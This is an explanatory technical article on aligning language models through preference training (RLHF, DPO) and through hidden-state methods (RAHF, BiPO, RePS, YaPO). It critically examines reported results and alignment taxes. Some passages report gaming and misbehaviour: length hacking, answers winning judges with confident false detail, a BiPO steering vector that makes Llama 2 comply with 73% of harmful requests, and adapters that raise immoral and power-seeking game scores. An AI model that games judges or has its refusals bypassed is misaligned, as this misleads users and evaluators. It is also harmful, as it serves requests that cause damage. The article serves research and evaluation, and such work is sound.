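# Aligning language models by controlling their hidden states instead of by preference training

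## Preference training and the alignment tax

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model so that people prefer its answers. It changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how the model continues a text. Since 2023 several research groups have proposed representation-level alignment, which uses the same feedback to work out how the model's internal vectors should change and then changes those vectors directly. Its appeal is a lower alignment tax, meaning that developers give up less to have an aligned model instead of an unaligned one. A lower tax might make deployed AI safer, or it might only make deployment cheaper. "Aligned" has no settled definition, but many papers use the one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which calls a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

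### From pretraining to preference pairs

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, training it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the pretrained GPT-3 produced a list of further writing assignments. This example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which made the present sequence of training stages standard.

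The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and developers train the model to reproduce them, which produces the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that expert demonstrations are laborious to collect and that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect. The third stage therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

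### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's comparisons of answers to build a numerical reward, then train the model to maximize it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how precisely any method can recover a single preference from the data.

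The team then trained a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that all answers to a prompt sit on one scale of quality, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways in which real preferences break the assumption: people's choices sometimes run in circles, and different annotators want different things.

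In the last step the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights toward answers with high scores. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how much the probabilities they give to answers differ. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it saw in training. Without the penalty, the language model can drift to odd texts that score highly but that nobody likes, or collapse onto a few stock answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to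 0.02, and worse with no penalty or with $\beta = 2$.

The method succeeded in its aim of producing answers that people prefer. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, though both models have 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same GPT-3.

### Direct preference optimization

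A poorly trained reward model can spoil everything that follows it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and PPO is hard to keep stable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both. It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

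$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

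$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The first fraction divides the chosen answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the SFT model. The second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls when the first fraction grows relative to the second, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in the fractions affects the loss.

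At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) \approx 0.139$ with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss drops to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

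DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training, so it takes considerably less compute than PPO. But Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's equivalent of the KL penalty constrains the model only at the optimum, not during the training that leads there, so DPO overfits more easily. Their survey also covers DPO's successors, including Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and simple preference optimization (SimPO), which drops the reference model. All of them still train on the probabilities of whole answers.

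### Hidden states and steering vectors

Representation-level alignment acts earlier in the computation, on the model's hidden states. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 in the largest GPT-3), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in that model). A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer. Each layer computes an update, partly from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Since layers add to the stream, a vector an engineer inserts at layer 15 remains in the sum at every later layer and can alter the output.

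A steering vector is a fixed vector $v$ added to a model's hidden state $h$ to push the output toward a behaviour. The state becomes $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

In a toy example, a model's hidden states have only two numbers. They average $(3, 1)$ over many chosen answers and $(1, 2)$ over the rejected ones. The difference, $v = (2, -1)$, can serve as a steering vector. The dot product of a hidden state with $v$ scores how far the state lies in the preferred direction, giving 5 for the chosen average and 0 for the rejected average. A new prompt produces $h = (1, 3)$, which scores $-1$. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h$. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(3, 2)$, which scores 4, close to the chosen average. With $\alpha = 5$, the result is $(11, -2)$, which scores 24. This state is far from any that the later layers received in training, and the text may well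 become incoherent.

A less visible hazard is that the vector $v$ captures every average difference between the two groups. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, $v$ will push the model toward length along with whatever else people liked about those answers.

### Representation engineering

The framework behind most of these methods comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which drew on earlier work that added difference vectors to hidden states. It separates reading concepts in the hidden states from controlling them. To read a concept such as honesty, Zou and colleagues feed the model pairs of inputs that differ mainly in that concept, record the hidden states, and extract the main direction along which the pairs differ. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three versions of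 Llama 2 Chat picked the right answer 32% of the time on average under standard scoring. Choosing answers by a truthfulness direction in the hidden states raised the average to between 57% and 61%. The hidden states evidently contained information about the truth that was missing from the models' answers. Zou and colleagues caution that a direction that works well for reading may not work well for control.

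Hidden states can be controlled with vectors or adapters. The simplest method adds the same vector for every prompt. A stronger method computes a contrast vector for each prompt by running it under two opposed instructions and taking the difference between the resulting hidden states, but this requires extra passes through the model for every answer. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, avoids these extra passes. The adapter learns to produce the steered hidden state $h+\alpha v$ itself, where $h$ is the original hidden state, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Engineers can then merge the adapter into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model answers.

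Editing hidden states during inference does not change the weights, so an operator can strengthen, weaken or remove the edit from one request to the next. This requires access to the hidden states while the model is running. An adapter requires a training run and afterwards behaves like any other change to the weights. The same is true of DPO, which developers can also run on a LoRA adapter, but DPO's training target is the probabilities of answers rather than hidden states.

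### Three kinds of alignment tax

According to Wiktionary, the phrase "alignment tax" goes back at least to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell and colleagues measured an alignment tax in 2021 by placing a long prompt of exemplary conversations before each task. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models somewhat better. It slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, at every model size.

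InstructGPT paid more. The table gives scores reported by Ouyang and colleagues for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
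| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, as in the last column, recovered most of the few-shot losses. Strengthening the KL penalty did not, and in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model losses remained even at 100 times the default value. Performance on DROP without examples hardly recovered, and most of that loss was already present in the SFT model. This suggests that a method that replaces only the preference stage would inherit part of the tax from supervised fine-tuning, though the comparison is loose because the SFT models in the table are not exactly the ones from which reinforcement learning started. These figures are for models from 2022 and are weak evidence of the size of the loss today.

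Benchmark losses are only one form of alignment tax. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) describes three. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computation needed at inference to make up the loss. For example, if the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between pretraining a model and aligning it well enough to release. The alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could complete it within three.

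The distinction matters for judging hidden-state methods because a method that reduces one tax can increase another. Contrast vectors avoid a training run but require extra computation for every answer, which is a performance tax on Leike's measure even if the answers are just as good. Most of the development tax comes from outside the final training runs. For the largest InstructGPT model, those runs used less than 2% of the computation GPT-3 needed, whereas Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT's total development cost is 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. People, data and trial runs presumably account for much of the gap, and a method that still needs human preference pairs still involves those expenses.

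### Judge scores

Most papers on representation-level alignment measure performance by having another language model score or compare answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and a judge model, originally GPT-4, grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has the judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model, and reports how often the model wins. These scores are cheap to obtain and track human preferences reasonably well overall, but the judges tend to favour longer answers and polished formatting. AlpacaEval's developers later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long but does not correct for style. The length bias is a serious problem here because preference training itself tends to lengthen answers, a failure that Raheja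 and Pochhi call length hacking, and a steering vector built from the same preference pairs can lengthen them too.

An unchanged score from a model judge is also weak evidence that there is no alignment tax. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained a model to decline questions it could not answer, then had GPT-4 rate its helpfulness on requests such as summaries and creative writing. The average rating went from 8.62 to 8.61. This suggests that the model stayed about as helpful on everyday requests, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse at problems with a right answer, where InstructGPT's losses had appeared.

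### Replacement or addition

How much of the alignment tax a hidden-state method can avoid depends on the model it starts from. Zou and colleagues obtained many of their results with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model without such training must first be explicitly taught what people prefer before its hidden states can supply a useful direction. Its method therefore fine-tunes on preference pairs, extracts the difference in hidden states, and then trains the adapter that goes into the final model. If a hidden-state method replaces RLHF or DPO, it should be compared with their full alignment tax. If developers apply it to a model that has already been through preference training, it adds a further, smaller tax to the existing one,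 and is worth using only if it provides something the earlier training did not.

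## RAHF, which trains an adapter toward preferred hidden states

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) is an early attempt to replace RLHF and DPO with a hidden-state method. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released it in December 2023 and published it at ACL in August 2024. They teach one or two copies of an SFT model the difference between chosen and rejected answers, then train a LoRA adapter to reproduce a magnified version of that difference in the hidden states. They claim that RAHF gives better answers than RLHF and DPO and needs less computation than RLHF.

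### LoRRA, the precursor

The adapter step comes from Zou and colleagues, who called it low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). To make Llama 2 Chat more truthful, they used the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" to compute a contrast vector for each token of ordinary answers. They then trained adapters on the attention weights so that, without either instruction in the prompt, the model would produce its usual hidden state plus five times the contrast vector.

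Training took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 42.3%. Adding the contrast vectors during inference worked better, at 47.9%, but needed more than three times the computation.

LoRRA works only if the model already reacts differently to the two phrases. A chat model does when the phrases concern truthfulness. Zou and colleagues could read truthfulness from almost all the middle and late layers of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, whereas their accuracy often fell in the later layers of the pretrained version. "What people prefer" is a vaguer concept than truth, so Liu and colleagues added a preference-learning stage before the contrast.

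### Two ways to teach the preference

The first variant, single-model contrastive instruction tuning (SCIT), trains one model with two opposite instructions. One instruction describes a good, respectful and honest assistant whose answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, among other qualities. The other describes a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant. The model learns to associate chosen answers with the good instruction and rejected answers with the bad one. For a query $q$ and an answer $r$, let $p$ be the instruction that matches the answer and $p^*$ the opposite instruction. The loss for that answer is

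$$-\log\frac{\pi(r\mid p,q)}{\pi(r\mid p,q)+\pi(r\mid p^*,q)}.$$

If the answer is equally probable under both instructions, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the answer is three times as probable under the matching instruction, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.288. The formula has the same logistic shape as the DPO loss, but it compares one answer under two instructions instead of two answers to one prompt. Liu and colleagues took this training stage from hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), an existing method that ends with the fine-tuned model. For SCIT, they dropped an HIR term that directly raises the answer's probability.

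The second variant, Dual, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of the SFT model to reproduce the chosen answers and another to reproduce the rejected ones. Neither copy's training data includes the special instructions.

### The alignment loss

Both variants then run the same query and answer through the network twice, once under the good instruction and once under the bad one. In SCIT a single model handles both passes. In Dual, the model trained on chosen answers handles the first and the model trained on rejected answers handles the second. The difference at layer $l$ is

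$$v_l = A_{p^+,l}-A_{p^-,l},$$

where $A$ stands for the hidden states at that layer, one for each token, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the good and bad instructions.

A chosen and a rejected answer usually differ in length, and their tokens do not line up. Using the same answer in both passes avoids this problem and keeps the length and wording of the two answers from directly affecting $v_l$. They can still affect it indirectly if the first stage teaches the model that good answers are long.

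The last step trains a LoRA adapter to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Align}}=\big\|A_{\mathrm{LoRA},l}-(A_{\mathrm{base},l}+\alpha v_l)\big\|_2.$$

$A_{\mathrm{LoRA},l}$ is the hidden state the model produces with the adapter, and $A_{\mathrm{base},l}$ is the hidden state without it. The expression in parentheses is the target, the original state moved by $\alpha$ times the preference difference $v_l$. The double bars measure the distance between the adapter's output and the target. Suppose the original state at a token is $(1, 3)$ and $v_l = (0.4, -0.2)$. With $\alpha = 5$, the target is $(3, 2)$. An adapter that moves the state only to $(2.4, 2.3)$ leaves a distance of about 0.67, which further training reduces.

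Because $v_l$ varies by prompt and token, the adapter can learn a different shift for each context, which a single steering vector cannot do. The factor of 5 also probably puts the target well beyond the hidden states of a model trained only to imitate chosen answers. Liu and colleagues intend this, and describe the goal as a direction better than the one from the starting model to the model trained on chosen answers.

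They took $\alpha = 5$ and the choice of layers from LoRRA, using every second layer from 10 to 18 in a 32-layer model. For Dual, they fitted the adapter on only the first 64 tokens of each answer, because the instruction's influence faded after that and including later tokens made the results worse. SCIT used up to 512 tokens.

### Results against DPO and plain fine-tuning

All the main experiments started from Llama-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by AI models, although the "HF" in RAHF stands for "human feedback". The table gives the main results. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The six standard benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

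| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average on six benchmarks (%) | ToxiGen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | not reported | 54.94 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 73.48 | 4.772 | 55.94 | 49.89 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 55.39 | 43.09 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 4.784 | 56.22 | 48.62 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 56.50 | 59.26 |
| RAHF, Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 56.58 | 50.85 |
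| RAHF, SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 57.27 | 67.45 |

The hidden-state step seems to improve results considerably. HIR, which is roughly SCIT without that step, has an AlpacaEval win rate of 61.81%, compared with 87.44% for SCIT. Fine-tuning on chosen answers, which produces one of the two models in Dual, has a win rate of 73.48%, compared with 86.98% for Dual. Part of both gains may come from extra data, since Liu and colleagues fitted the adapters on a second portion of UltraFeedback that they did not use to train the HIR and fine-tuning baselines.

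Preference learning is just as necessary, and two results support Liu and colleagues' case for doing it first. LoRRA alone, which read the contrast from a model that had never learned the preference, scored 4.407 on MT-Bench, below every method in the table. A version that learned only from the chosen answers, without the contrast, scored 5.219.

The advantage over DPO is much smaller. SCIT leads DPO by about 30 of the 805 prompts on AlpacaEval but scores below it on MT-Bench. Dual leads DPO on MT-Bench by 0.058 points, scoring higher in four of the eight subject categories and lower in the other four, with only ten conversations in each. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, Dual's lead was larger on MT-Bench (6.06 to 5.18) and slightly smaller on AlpacaEval (94.19% to 91.63%). Liu and colleagues gave no Mistral results for SCIT. DPO also trained on less data, using only the first portion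 of UltraFeedback.

Six volunteers also each compared 100 pairs of answers, picking the more helpful, truthful and harmless one or declaring a tie. SCIT won 41% of its comparisons with DPO, tied 38% and lost 21%. Dual won 35% of its own comparisons with DPO, tied 43% and lost 22%. With six match-ups, this implies about 100 comparisons for each. If those were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as SCIT's about one time in 60, and one as large as Dual's about one time in nine. So people probably preferred SCIT's answers to this DPO model's, and the evidence for Dual is weaker.

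It's less clear that the preferred answers were more truthful. Liu and colleagues give two examples in which they judge the RAHF answers the best. One prompt asked for a summary of a website called Lottadigital. The Dual model described a lottery software company in Malta, founded in 2016, with several industry awards, while the PPO model described a marketing agency founded in 2015 by a Michael Lotts. The accounts conflict, and the models had no way to look the company up. The other prompt asked for a table of the planets and their dimensions. SCIT's table gave Mars a diameter of 6,371 km, which is the Earth's radius. Dual's gave Mercury a mass of about 303 million kg, which is too small by a factor of about a quadrillion. Liu and colleagues call both tables accurate. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show how an answer can gain approval by adding confident detail.

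Liu and colleagues claim that RAHF also protects against noisy labels, arguing that methods such as DPO expose the model directly to errors in the preference data. But RAHF's first stage trains directly on the same data, and none of the experiments varies the amount of noise.

SCIT raised the average on the six benchmarks by 2.33 points over the starting model, with over two-thirds of the gain coming from TruthfulQA. DPO, PPO and plain fine-tuning also raised the average. Since these methods showed no noticeable performance tax on these tests, the experiment gives no sign that RAHF reduces one.

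### The PPO baseline

RAHF's widest margins are over RLHF. The volunteers preferred SCIT to the PPO model in 88% of comparisons and the reverse in 1%. But the PPO model was a weak baseline. It lost to text-davinci-003 more often than it won, and its AlpacaEval win rate was nearly 29 points below that of plain fine-tuning on chosen answers.

PPO training had not failed completely, since it matched plain fine-tuning on MT-Bench and slightly exceeded it on the six benchmarks. One possible cause is the KL penalty, whose coefficient Liu and colleagues set to 0.2, at least ten times the values that gave the best human ratings for InstructGPT. Coefficients are only roughly comparable between reward models with different scales, but too strong a penalty would keep the model close to its starting point. AlpacaEval scores for the starting model would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues do not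 report them.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how RAHF compares with well-tuned RLHF. DPO is the more informative baseline because it did improve substantially on plain fine-tuning, and RAHF's results against it are mixed.

### Strength and choice of layers

Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the size of the push in the alignment loss.

| $\alpha$ | SCIT, AlpacaEval (%) | SCIT, six benchmarks (%) | Dual, AlpacaEval (%) | Dual, six benchmarks (%) |
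|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.28 | 55.78 | 73.74 | 56.10 |
| 5 | 87.44 | 57.27 | 86.98 | 56.58 |
| 10 | 67.50 | 57.72 | 70.67 | 55.65 |

At $\alpha = 1$, RAHF does about as well on AlpacaEval as plain fine-tuning on chosen answers, or a little worse. At $\alpha = 10$, it loses everything it gained at $\alpha = 5$. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to disruption of the model's original hidden states, and later theoretical work gives reasons to expect that too strong an intervention will do harm. With only three values tested, the best setting could lie anywhere between 1 and 10.

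Stable benchmark averages are weak evidence that an intervention does not harm performance. SCIT's average on the six benchmarks continues to rise at $\alpha = 10$, even as its AlpacaEval win rate falls by 20 points. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, so a model can do well on them while its writing deteriorates. An average can also hide a large drop on one benchmark. Dual's average falls by less than a point between $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$, but its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, drops from 15.16% to 9.25%.

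The choice of layers matters even more. Moving the intervention to layers 20 to 28 cut Dual's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.98% to 26.93%, and SCIT's to 76.25%. Using early layers gave 58.32% for Dual and 62.40% for SCIT. Liu and colleagues explain that the differences between hidden states grow with depth, so the same $\alpha$ has a stronger effect in late layers. Dual also trains its two models separately, so their hidden states may come to differ for reasons unrelated to preference. The settings borrowed from LoRRA happened to work well for Llama-2-7B, but a developer with a different model may need to search for new ones, and every trial run adds to the development work.

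### What RAHF costs

Liu and colleagues describe RAHF as computationally efficient but don't report training times, counts of arithmetic operations or memory use for any method, so one can only compare the training procedures.

SCIT's first stage is a fine-tuning run with the same settings Liu and colleagues used for HIR, where they updated all seven billion parameters over two passes through the data. SCIT then trains an adapter for 500 steps of 16 examples each. Dual needs two fine-tuning runs, one on chosen and one on rejected answers, and then 2,500 adapter steps of eight examples each. The DPO baseline trained only a LoRA adapter, but its reference model was the one that Dual fine-tuned on chosen answers. The full DPO recipe therefore takes one fine-tuning run and one adapter run, which is one fine-tuning run fewer than Dual.

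RAHF probably takes less computation than PPO, but nothing in the paper suggests that it takes less than DPO. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that the first stage makes up about four-fifths of SCIT's computation, and found that with only 250 preference pairs SCIT still beat DPO on AlpacaEval.

RAHF also does not reduce the cost of data in the main experiments, since it uses the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. The two need about the same compute at inference, because both end in a LoRA adapter. Of Leike's three alignment taxes, RAHF may therefore lower the development tax relative to RLHF, mainly by removing the reward model and reinforcement learning, both of which DPO had already removed.

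### Recognising harm and avoiding it

The paper's only safety test uses ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated sentences. Some are benign and others are harmful, though the harm is often only implied. The model has to identify the harmful ones. SCIT did so with 67.45% accuracy, compared with 59.26% for DPO and 50.85% for Dual. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method did not harm the model's safety and that SCIT significantly improved its ability to identify harmful statements.

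The second conclusion fits the figures, at least for SCIT. The first would need a score for the starting model, which the results omit. It would also need a test of what the model writes, because a model's ability to recognise hateful sentences does not determine whether it will write them when asked. SCIT's training could also improve its score without making its answers any safer, because the training consists of telling good answers from bad ones under explicit instructions. Dual's answers were about as popular with judges as SCIT's, yet its ToxiGen accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give if half of the sentences were harmful, so on this evidence a model's popularity with judges does not indicate how well it recognises harm.

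Zou and colleagues measured conduct more directly by testing LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores a player's immoral and power-seeking actions. They trained adapters on Llama 2 Chat to move its hidden states away from both tendencies, then averaged the results over 30 games. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and the power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while the game reward hardly changed (19.5 to 19.4). Training an adapter in the opposite direction raised the immorality score to 110.0, so the same technique can make a model behave worse. Liu and colleagues ran no comparable test on RAHF and did not measure how its models respond to harmful requests.

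## Steering vectors learned from preference pairs

A single steering vector is simpler than RAHF's adapter, and computing one can take as few as 100 preference pairs. If a single vector could replace RLHF or DPO, most of the computation in the preference stage would be unnecessary.

### Why an average can miss the behaviour

The simplest vector is a difference of averages, like the one in the earlier toy example. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common baseline, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. It runs each question through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the hidden states at those letters for question $i$ of $N$, the vector is

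$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right).$$

The two inputs differ by a single token, so topic, wording and length cancel out. But the hidden state is taken at an answer letter the model did not choose, and the model may go on to write something quite different. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a wealth-seeking dataset, where a question asks whether to keep a find of buried gold secret or report it to the authorities. When the researchers appended the letter for keeping it secret and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, the chat version of Llama-2-7B went on to say that it could not recommend claiming the wealth secretly.

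With harmful requests, the same mismatch appeared in nearly all the training examples. If the model is about to refuse after either letter, the difference between the two hidden states contains little information about what compliance would look like. Averaging over more examples of the same kind doesn't solve this.

### BiPO, which trains the vector

Cao and colleagues therefore train the vector on its effect on whole answers. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses pairs in which $y_T$ shows the target behaviour and $y_O$ the opposite. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts $v$ to minimise

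$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_T\mid x)}{\pi(y_T\mid x)}-d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_O\mid x)}{\pi(y_O\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model, and $\pi_{dv}$ is the same model with $dv$ added to its hidden states at one layer. With $d=1$, this is the DPO loss, except that training changes the vector $v$ instead of the model's weights. The reference model is the model without the vector, so there is no second copy to store.

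The coefficient $d$ is $1$ or $-1$, chosen at random for each batch. When it is $-1$, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the opposite answer becomes more likely. Suppose that adding $v$ doubles the probability of the target answer and halves that of the opposite one, while subtracting $v$ changes neither. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.626 when $d=1$ but stays at 0.693 when $d=-1$, so training keeps changing $v$ until subtraction works too. Subtracting a tiny vector would automatically have the opposite effect of adding it, because log-probabilities change almost in proportion to small changes in the hidden states, but useful vectors are too large for this to hold.

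Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so BiPO trains 4,096 parameters, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 65,536. BiPO reduces computation much less than it reduces parameters, because every training step still has to score two complete answers and send gradients back through all the layers above the vector. For Llama 2, Cao and colleagues trained each AI persona vector, such as the one for power-seeking, for 20 passes over the data.

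GPT-4 then rated the model's answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour. For power-seeking, the average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For wealth-seeking, the corresponding scores were 1.46, 1.89 and 1.25. BiPO produced a wider range than CAA on all four personas tested. The vectors also worked on Vicuna, a different fine-tune of Llama 2, so developers may be able to reuse a vector across closely related models.

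BiPO differed most from CAA on harmful requests. Adding a BiPO vector made Llama 2 answer 73% of them, compared with 0% for the original model and for CAA. Subtracting the vector cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak, a text suffix optimised to defeat refusals, from 16% to 0%. However, Cao and colleagues first had to fine-tune a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests to get the compliant answers for training.

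Adding or subtracting the persona vectors barely changed Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects. The model scored 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with it. These results cover only normal steering strength, although some of the paper's most striking examples of steered text use twice that.

Cao and colleagues also used the power-seeking pairs to compare BiPO with a LoRA adapter trained with DPO. BiPO gave a much wider range of behaviour, and scaling or reversing the adapter did not give comparable control. But the DPO training made only two passes over the data and, unlike BiPO's, never reversed the adapter's sign. The experiment shows that BiPO gives better adjustable control of one trait. It doesn't test whether a vector could replace broad preference training, which the Llama 2 chat model had already received.

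### RePS and YaPO

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains an intervention to promote a concept in one direction and suppress it in the other. RePS does not compare the result to the unsteered model's probabilities. Such a comparison discourages large departures from the original model, which may be a handicap when the goal is to produce text the model would rarely write.

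The main alternative to steering is an ordinary prompt asking for the same thing. *AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark for methods that control language models, found representation steering "far behind" simple prompting and fine-tuning. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues report that RePS substantially narrows the gap with prompting and outperforms existing steering methods trained to imitate example text. That result doesn't show whether RePS outperforms BiPO, which also trains on preferences. RePS has a clearer advantage over prompting in suppressing a concept, where it withstands jailbreak prompts that defeat an instruction in the prompt.

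Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, keep BiPO's loss but learn the vector in a different space. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features, many of which researchers can describe approximately. Their concern is that a vector in the ordinary hidden-state space mixes many concepts at once. YaPO changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h'=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{Enc}(h)+d\lambda v)\big)+\big(h-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(h))\big).$$

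The encoder turns $h$ into features, and YaPO adds the vector to them at strength $\lambda$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder converts the result back into a hidden state. The last term adds back the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. YaPO uses the same vector for every prompt, whereas DSPA chooses features for each prompt.

Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO reference-free, but its loss still divides by the unsteered model's probabilities, just as BiPO's does. YaPO also uses more parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, its vector has about 65,000 entries, compared with 2,304 for a vector in the model's ordinary hidden-state space.

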